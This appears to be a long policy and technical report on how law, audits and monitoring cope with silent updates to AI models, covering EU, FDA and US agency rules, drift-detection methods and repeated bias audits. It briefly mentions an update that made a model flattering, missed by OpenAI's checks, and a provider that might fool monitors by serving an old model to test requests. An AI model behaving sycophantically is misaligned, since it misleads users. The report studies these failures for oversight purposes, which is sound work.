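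That last case resembles the hiring example in which Google redirected requests to a newer model. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would therefore have to judge whether Google's redirect substantially modified the firm's product, even if the firm had not noticed the redirect. The general-purpose system usually has no conformity assessment of its own to compare the new version with.

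Providers also have some control over how often the trigger applies to them. CERRE points out that they make a strategic choice in how broadly they define the initial assessment. An assessment that covers "successor models that pass these tests" could spare a firm repeated paperwork and still protect applicants if the tests are good, but would let almost any successor through if they are weak. The Act sets no numerical threshold to settle the matter, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

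### Treating an update as a change of rule

When a public agency updates its model, it may in effect be changing the law that people live under. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before changing it, but a retrained model can alter who receives a benefit while the text of the rule stays the same. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) proposes to close this gap with what he calls a material-model-change trigger, which no court or legislature has adopted. The need for such a measure is growing, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

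Four kinds of effect can make a change material:

- **Outcomes.** The update shifts the rate at which the agency approves or denies applications, or how approvals are spread across protected groups. A shift larger than a threshold set in advance would create a presumption that the agency owes the public some further process.
- **Reasoning.** The model starts to rely on different factors. If a disability system moves from work history to medical evidence, applicants need to send different documents, even if the approval rate stays the same.
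- **Populations.** Accuracy improves overall but gets worse for a particular group.
- **Architecture.** The agency moves to a different kind of model, which may deserve more scrutiny than retraining the old one.

After a material change, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effect, and update its records. Caputo presents this as lighter than the full procedure for a new rule. But he also argues that an agency that materially alters the standard it applies has in effect amended its rule, and should follow the existing procedure for amendments. He needs this argument because the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts cannot demand more procedure than the statute does. He says the burden should grow with the significance of the change, but does not specify when a change requires the full procedure.

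The agency would keep these records in a Model and System Dossier for every AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would describe what the system decides, how much discretion human reviewers have and whether they use it. It would also cover the training data, performance for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, and plans for monitoring it. It would record what explanations the system can give, every change to it, who is responsible for it, and what the vendor refuses to disclose. Without a dossier, an agency may have nothing to compare an updated model with. A system that recommends denying disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts mail, which would need hardly any.

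Caputo's proposal, which he calls deference to audit, would give agencies a reason to do this work. If an agency had kept its Dossier, run the required tests, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but a general claim that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough. Internal audit teams may miss the same problems as the colleagues they check, so Caputo would add outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office to examine the systems with the greatest impact.

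He also considers what a court should do when an agency has acted unlawfully. Cancelling every decision a system made could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault did not affect. He generally prefers that the court return the matter to the agency and leave the decisions in force meanwhile, though it may need to cancel them if the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people. A court could also order a specific repair or an external audit, and let a challenger's experts examine a vendor's secrets in confidence.

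The proposal depends on good audit standards, since an agency could complete every entry in the file and still have tested for the wrong things. It also relies heavily on vendors. An agency can't log a change that its vendor never mentioned, and it can't inspect a closed model to see whether its reasoning has changed. To address this, Caputo recommends that agencies write audit rights and access to data into the contract, and consider building public systems for core government functions.

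### Notices to users and reviews by type

An update can stay within every legal limit and still disrupt the work of people who have learned how the old version behaves. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule for deciding when to tell them, which they call threshold-based disclosure, is meant for this situation. The provider chooses a set of measurements that together describe how well the system is working, and the range in which it remains acceptable. If an update takes the system out of that range, the provider must escalate, for instance by reassessing it or rolling it back. Within the range, the rule is:

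if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update.

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at first deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after a later update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If accuracy changes by two points and the referral rate for older patients by seven, the distance is nine, and the update would require a notice if the threshold were eight.

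Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that helps hospital staff decide where to treat a stroke patient. A doctor in an emergency has no time to read release notes, so the program itself would show a banner: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." The doctor could tap once to see what had changed, and auditors would get a fuller record. The hospital would also confirm that it had received the notice. Otherwise, if a doctor who didn't know about the update sent a patient to the wrong place, the provider could show that the system was compliant and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff, but neither could show that the doctor had been in a position to know about the update.

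They offer no general method for choosing the measurements or the threshold and leave the provider to justify both for each system. The provider remains responsible for any decision that an update falls below the threshold, and reviewers can examine that decision later.

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* instead proposes sorting updates by type. An update that expands a model's capabilities, adds a feature or brings it to a new platform would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and policy would encourage updates that improve safety. Sorting by type is quick and can start before test results exist. But an update's type is a poor guide to the size of its effect, as Anthropic found when adding one sentence about word limits made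 Claude Code measurably worse.

### The urgent-care update under each trigger

Suppose a clinic's software uses the model from the demonstration to advise patients how soon to seek care, and that each trigger applies to it. For Caputo's trigger, suppose also that a public agency runs the clinic.

| Trigger | Would it catch the update? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Yes, if the plan's acceptance criteria cover urgent-care advice | The manufacturer could not release the update under the plan |
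| Substantial modification (EU) | Probably, since nobody planned the fall and it bears on the accuracy requirement | A new conformity assessment |
| Material model change (Caputo) | Yes, if the agency's outcome threshold is below 18 points, and possibly on reasoning too | Notice, an explanation and an updated Dossier, or the full procedure for amending a rule |
| Disclosure threshold (Ferrario and Hatherley) | Yes, if the measurements include urgent-care advice | A notice to staff, or escalation if the system is no longer acceptable |
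| Review by type (The Future Society) | Not reliably, since narrow retraining could pass for a minor improvement | Possibly no assessment |

The entry on reasoning is based on another test, in which Ciaperoni and colleagues estimated how much each word of a request contributed to the answer. For a representative request, the word "mild" gained the most influence after the retraining. A patient who politely calls their chest pain mild would want to know about that change. The architecture test would not have flagged the update, because the retraining left the model's basic structure unchanged.

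For the EU, the researchers say only that their figures are relevant evidence and that whether a new assessment is needed is a legal question.

Requiring notice of an update doesn't always stop it. The clinic could give the required notice and then release a model that tells people with urgent symptoms to wait. Notice helps if the people who receive it can object or switch to another system, which a patient at home usually can't do. The acceptance criteria in an FDA plan protect better against this kind of harm, because an update that fails them cannot be released under the plan.

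Nearly every "yes" in the table also depends on someone having measured urgent-care advice. The researchers knew to measure this because they had planted the harm themselves. A developer who believed the training data was sound might have tested only the model's medical knowledge, much as OpenAI's checks in April 2025 lacked a specific test for flattery. The demonstration shows that the procedure can document a harm once someone suspects it, but not how often a provider would suspect one.

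A clinic needs a minimum standard as well as a limit on change, because comparing two versions doesn't show whether the old one was any good. The original model failed to recommend immediate help in 66 of the 93 urgent cases, and an update that left this rate unchanged would have passed any test based on the size of the change.

### Where thresholds go wrong

Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages, 500 of them urgent. The update lowers the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 18.3 points among those 500 and changes nothing else. About 91 people would no longer get the advice they need, but the rate across all messages would fall by only 0.9 points, far below a ten-point threshold.

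In Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, the provider retrains the system after new scanner software changes the images it receives. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change more often. Their rule would catch this only if the provider had chosen to measure elderly patients separately.

One remedy is to set a threshold for each group, but checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 groups for a statistically significant change at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Results for small groups are also imprecise, so the tests may miss a real harm. It makes sense to name in advance the few groups for whom an error would be most serious, and to collect extra test cases for them.

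Many small changes can add up to a large one. If five updates each lower the urgent-care rate by four points, none crosses a ten-point threshold when the tester compares it with the previous version, but the total fall is 20 points. Ferrario and Hatherley avoid this by always comparing with the first deployment, so the third update would trigger a notice, at a total of 12 points. The EU definition also refers back to the initial assessment. Caputo asks only what "the update" changes, so small changes could accumulate unnoticed unless the agency also checks the running total in its change log.

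If updates are always compared with a fixed baseline, every update after the system passes the threshold triggers another notice, however trivial the change, and users will learn to ignore the notices. The provider could reset the baseline after each disclosure or review, but should not reset it at any other time, or small changes would again add up unnoticed.

Updating one system can also cause harm in another. CERRE describes a hospital in which one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be on the ward. An update to the first program improves its accuracy for elderly patients and falls within a plan that its provider declared in advance. But the second program's developers tested it on the old scores, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily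 made a substantial modification. Only the hospital sees both programs, so it needs to list what depends on each score and test the programs together.

Finally, a trigger can delay an urgent repair. If the clinic discovered that people with chest pain were getting advice to wait from its updated model, restoring the old rate would be another change of 18 points. A rule based only on size would delay that repair, just as it should have delayed the harmful update. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for a distance that penalises deterioration more than improvement, and The Future Society would make safety updates easier to release. Under both approaches, someone must decide which direction is safer. A model that sends more people to hospital will catch more emergencies but also cause more needless visits, and a provider in a hurry may describe almost any update as a safety fix.

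In an emergency, returning to the last version that passed review is usually better than releasing a repair, since somebody has already tested that version. If that isn't possible, the provider could release the repair at once, tell users, and complete the review by a fixed date. This exception to review before release should expire if the provider misses that date, or emergency releases will become the normal way to avoid review.

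### The case for light review

Delaying updates can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because no single update causes it. In one of Caputo's examples, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may handle long COVID badly until the agency retrains it. He warns that requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment would freeze such systems. To show what full procedure can involve, he cites the recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction to the rule. An agency that faced a similar process for each update might keep using a model it knew was worse.

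A low threshold can also cover people the rules were not meant for. CERRE gives the example of a company whose staff all use a general-purpose assistant, including human resources employees who ask it to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. If that were enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary employers would take on duties designed for software developers.

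Even the proposal to scale review to the type of update may require more work than it appears to. Most of the updates The Future Society counted could raise systemic risk, largely through the kinds of change for which it proposes a comprehensive assessment. If most updates need the most demanding review, reviewers will have less time for the dangerous ones.

These are good arguments against lengthy procedure, but much weaker ones against measurement. Once a deployer has assembled a few hundred representative cases, running them through two versions of a model costs little compared with a public consultation or a conformity assessment, and the deployer can reuse the cases for the next update. Caputo similarly points out that one audit of a system can support many individual decisions. A sensible light regime would therefore measure nearly every update that the provider or deployer knows about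 in time, and reserve notices and reviews for the few that exceed a set threshold.

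## Detecting that a model in use has changed

A deployer can review an update in advance only if it knows the update is coming, and providers seldom announce changes to the way they serve a model. Ordinary monitoring won't reveal such a change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out in its classification of AI failures that the model still answers promptly and without error messages, so an alarm based on error rates does not go off. To detect the change, someone has to examine what the answers say.

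### The 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and one test asked whether a number was prime. In the original results, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June.

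Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) and concluded that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In most cases neither version did the division. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). The original study had shown a change in behaviour but had not shown a loss of capability.

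Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are compatible because they used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites are easy to spot because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30.

The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs worked, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The programs had improved, but a customer whose software ran them directly would have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the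 model is as capable as before.

The study found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on a medical licensing exam changed between versions, although its accuracy fell by only about four points. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. Running each version twice made it possible to estimate how much of that 27% was chance. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of answers, and the two June runs differed on 7.0%.

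OpenAI had labelled the two versions, so the researchers knew they differed. Detecting a change when the model's name stays the same requires frequent testing, which can be expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the text. These can reveal a change that doesn't show in the text, such as a drop from 60% to 55% in the probability of the most likely token.

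Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because the provider's servers handle requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the request N times in each of two periods and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
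2. Average each token's log-probability within each period, and then average the absolute differences:

   S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods.
3. The test pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the S for the two actual periods.

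For example, if the averages for three tokens move by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, S is 0.2. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits produce an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.008, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. Some alterations were as small as a single step of further training. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the margins of error overlap, so the method's clearest advantage is its price. At the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. However, the $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

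The deployer sets the false-alarm rate by choosing how small the p-value must be to trigger an alarm. The usual 5% threshold is far too lenient for hourly tests, since it would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

The main obstacle is access. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and each endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model. A provider can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

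### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it. They counted a suspected change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

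| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

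Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. The company hosting such a model can alter how it runs even though the published weights don't change. Part of the imbalance comes from the sample, because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that serve open-weight models. But those companies also had more suspected changes per endpoint, about 1.1 a year compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together.

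In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes they had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so all 37 remain suspected, although the threshold was strict enough that most are unlikely to be due to chance. The same threshold would have missed smaller changes, so the lack of suspected changes at OpenAI doesn't prove that its models stayed the same.

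### Border-input tracking

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for endpoints that return only text, as most do. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token, so it nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a slight change to the model usually doesn't alter that answer. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. The answer then varies from one request to the next, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect with an ordinary prompt and extremely easy to detect with a border input.

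Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and variation between servers make them fairly common. To find them, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each border input and later asks again. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if

Ŝ₁ ≠ Ŝ₂,

where Ŝ₁ is the set of different tokens among the reference answers and Ŝ₂ is the set among the later ones.

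If k tokens are tied and equally likely, and there are n₁ reference answers and n₂ later ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

The chance of a false alarm is 25% with two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three later answers, because three answers will often be identical by luck. With ten later answers it falls to 0.2%. If a change breaks the tie and leaves a single answer, the chance of missing it is at most 1/k^n₁, where k is the number of tied tokens and n₁ the number of reference answers. This is negligible with 50 reference answers. The test can't detect a change that leaves the tie intact.

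Three later answers are cheap but too few for this strict rule, so the experiments used a graded measure, the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σₜ |p(t) − q(t)|.

Here p(t) is the share of reference answers that consist of token t, and q(t) is the share of later ones. If the reference answers split evenly between two tokens and the later answers are all just one of those two, the distance is 0.5. The researchers averaged this distance over five prompts. The method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and running a full test every hour cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

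The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found border inputs on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints (78%). In an earlier search, they found some for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none for the same model on Amazon's platform after nearly 15,000 requests. They also found none for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The software firm in the hiring example uses a later model from that line, so it might have to monitor that model another way.

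In a live trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in the changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven had no direct confirmation. After a change, some border inputs may stop working, and the deployer then has to search for new ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using the same prompts for every model, but each check takes 800 short requests.

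### What an alarm leaves unknown

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, but new weights could have set off the same alarm. Some endpoints are also so erratic that detecting a change means little. For one model hosted by DeepInfra, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm.

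An alarm also doesn't show that any decision has changed. A shift in the reply to "x" may not affect how the model scores a CV. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, and was probably a superficial fix.

The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that decisions are unaffected. A test prompt of "x" will not trigger a new filter on biology questions, and a provider could shorten the model's answers without affecting the first token. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly check would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to move a daily average much. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial services claiming to sell access to well-known models, similarly warns that passing a related test is evidence only about the samples tested. A dishonest provider could also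 recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues think the inconsistencies could expose it.

The hardest question is which past decisions the change affected. The alarm gives only a rough date, so every decision since the last clean check is suspect. Suppose an employer scores 400 CVs a day and the alarm comes three days late. That leaves 1,200 doubtful scores, perhaps including the score of 68 that kept the applicant in the hiring example off the shortlist. To find out that the old model would have given her 73, the employer would have to run her CV through that model, which may no longer be available. Rerunning older CVs on the new model can show how often scores change, but not what the old model would have given her.

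### A routine that combines an alarm with real cases

A deployer can cover some of these gaps by pairing a cheap alarm with a fixed set of cases from its own work.

1. Choose about 300 past cases and save the complete input for each, including the instructions to the model. Include many close to the cut-off, and some from any group that an error would hurt most. Have a person record the right outcome where there is one.
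2. Run the whole set at least twice while the model appears stable, and count how many outcomes differ. This is the normal level of noise.
3. Run the alarm every hour, using log-probabilities if the API returns them and border inputs if it doesn't. Keep a dated record of the results.
4. Run the cases again after every alarm, and once a week even without one. Compare the outcomes case by case, and note which way each one moved.
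5. If the differences exceed a threshold set in advance, send borderline decisions to a person and mark every decision since the last clean run for possible review.

If 9 of the 300 outcomes normally differ between runs and 30 differ after an alarm, the change has probably altered real decisions. If the number is still about 9, the deployer can record the alarm and keep using the model.

Comparing outcomes is simple when the output is a score or a yes or no. For longer text, such as letters to patients, a deployer can use the test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which checks whether answers from two periods differ more than answers from the same period do. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it typically detected 77.4% of altered models at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models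 differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. Because the test detects any difference in wording, a person still has to judge whether the new letters give different advice.

The alarm will miss changes that affect only certain subjects, a small share of requests, or the later part of an answer. The fixed cases can catch some of these, but they will miss changes that come and go between weekly runs, and changes that affect only kinds of applicant not in the set. If an update affects one case in 200, a random set of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no affected cases. The set also becomes less representative as the deployer's work changes, so it needs new cases from time to time, each with its own baseline. Both the alarm and the fixed cases will miss any change that happened before the first run. They can show that outcomes have shifted, but not that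 a model has become more biased, unless someone has built the cases to test for bias, as in the year-long re-audit in the next section.

A journalist or regulator can check for changes in any model that the public can buy access to, but needs the deployer's instructions and cut-off to reproduce the deployer's decisions. A rejected applicant usually doesn't even know which model to test.

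## Auditing a model that keeps changing

An applicant who cannot test a hiring model has to rely on someone else's test. In a fairness audit, an independent examiner tests whether a system treats groups of people differently and reports the result. An employer may then rely on that report for months. The provider can update the model at any point during that time, but the report will still describe the version that was audited.

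How quickly an audit result goes out of date depends on how much the auditor claimed. A finding that the model gives more money to graduates of famous universities can stay true through many updates. An update is much more likely to falsify the finding that it gives them €17,000 more, or that it passes the legal test if it passed only narrowly.

### Repeating one audit over 13 months

Facchini tested how long such results last by running the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each language model received a short start-up pitch with the founder's name and university, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Only the name and university varied, so any consistent difference in the amount had to come from them.

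The names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Half of the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended a less prestigious university in the US, the UK or China. There were 216 founders, and each model assessed every founder 25 times, so auditing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The October round used six pitches from different industries, and the three rounds together took 248,400 calls.

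Graduates of elite universities received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across models from five providers. Facchini doesn't argue that this is unfair, since an investor might have sound reasons to value a degree. The preference suits the study because it is large and common enough for changes in it to show up.

Facchini reports its size as Cohen's d:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

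The standard deviation describes how widely the amounts vary. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.47. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

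Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives d, which lets an auditor compare models whose amounts differ greatly, but d can also mislead. Between Mistral's older model and its successor, d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. An auditor should report both d and the gap in euros.

### The same model name a year later

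Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. It was a pinned version, dated April 14, 2025. The table gives d for six of the nine effects Facchini measured. A minus sign means the group received less.

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
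| French name (compared with White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name (compared with White American) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Facchini had saved the original prompts, and the September 2026 prompts matched them exactly, so the wording can't explain the change. The October repeat shows roughly how much the results vary over a few weeks. The elite premium moved by 0.10 in a year but only 0.01 in the next five weeks, whereas the figure for female founders moved about as much in those five weeks as it had in the year.

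The study shows that the pattern changed, but its evidence for any single effect is much weaker. There were only 36 founder names, and a model may react to one name rather than to the group that name represents. Facchini therefore tested whether each change held consistently across names, and corrected for having made nine comparisons. None of the nine changes was statistically significant after the correction. The closest was the loss of the French premium, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.131 after. For the elite premium, the figures were 0.084 and 0.585.

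The study also does not show why the answers changed. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or put different weights under the same name, and an auditor could not tell which from the answers. The 2025 responses also carried no record of which model produced them, so Facchini has to rely on the saved program code to identify it. Facchini settled on the theory behind the study only after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can illustrate the theory but not independently test it.

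Results from two newer models show how hard it is to set a baseline. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, a change that passed the stricter test. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, which did not pass, and it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Facchini regards GPT-5.6 Sol as unstable rather than changed. One repeat per model can't show whether Claude's rise was a lasting change or an unusually large fluctuation. An auditor who runs a test only once can't know how much the result would have changed by the following month anyway.

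### When a new model takes over

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available, so Facchini audited their successors. These all favoured elite founders too, but the overall pattern of effects differed between old and new models for every provider. Only OpenAI's old and new models ran on the same day. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the runs were a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from that of anything else the provider changed in that time.

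DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders shifted from the amounts it gave to the choice of whom to fund. The older model, V3.1, funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor, V4 Pro, funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the gap had shrunk by two-thirds. But if every refusal is counted as zero euros, the gap grew from €31,421 to €75,055.

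An audit of a hiring tool can miss a change in the same way. If an update makes the tool reject more applicants from one group, those it still shortlists may be stronger and score higher on average. An audit of only the shortlisted applicants would then show an improvement, so the audit has to include everyone who applied.

Google's redirect from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, described at the start of the hiring example, took effect between Facchini's last two rounds. The elite premium rose from 0.41 in the older model to 0.61 in the newer one, and the premium for female founders rose from 0.25 to 0.47. If a firm had properly audited gemini-3.7-flash in September, its software would still request that name in October, but the audit's figures would describe a model the firm was no longer using.

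### Who controls the evidence

Facchini explains these results with a theory he calls evidence anchoring, in which how long an audit result stays valid depends on where the bias comes from and who decides when the model changes. A bias may be specific to one model, such as a flaw from its training, or shared by a class of models that learned from similar data. Either the organisation that relies on the audit controls the model, as an employer does when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, or a provider does.

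An employer that rents a model doesn't control when it changes, so it doesn't know when its audit expires, as it would if it ran the model itself. A bias found in the audit may well carry over to the next model, as the elite premium did, but the evidence is about the old one. Facchini calls this evidence misanchored. The employer still has to answer for the new model, using measurements of one that may no longer be available.

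Facchini proposes two solutions. One is to audit a provider's successive models as a group, so that the finding still holds after a model is replaced. This works for a finding about the direction of a widespread bias, but not for one about its size. In September 2026, the elite premium ranged from 0.34 to 0.77 across six models, so a regulator who knew that all six had one still wouldn't know whether a particular model stayed within a numerical limit. Facchini also picked a bias that he expected every model to share, whereas the premium for French names in GPT-4.1 seems to have vanished within a year.

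The other is to give the employer back some control by requiring providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable, and state in every response which model produced it. A version record would have revealed Google's redirect, but not whatever happened to Claude Fable 5.1, whose responses carried the same model name in September and October.

### What providers promise in writing

To see how much control customers have now, Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of five providers and of Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models. The table covers generally available models and reflects the documents as of October 29, 2026.

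| Company | Stated minimum notice of retirement | Notice for a model in the study | What the contract allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, with shutdown on January 14, 2027 | OpenAI may update its services; customers may leave if an update materially reduces what they can do |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large (2411): 3 months | Discontinuation after "reasonable" notice, with no number of days |
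| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still active | Termination on 30 days' notice |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1: only the removal date is on record | No guarantee of stability without a separate order |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability |

Providers make the longer promises in documentation, which they can rewrite at any time. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for instance, is not in its commercial terms. OpenAI's policy allows a period shorter than six months for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say why it halved the period in this case.

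Facchini did the classification alone with the help of a language model, so nobody has independently checked it. A large customer may also have negotiated better terms. For everyone else, the longest stated notice is six months, while New York City accepts an audit for a year.

### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

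The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure one has taken place.

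The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor also calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's rate with that of the most successful group. The employer then publishes a summary of the results. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, though ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply.

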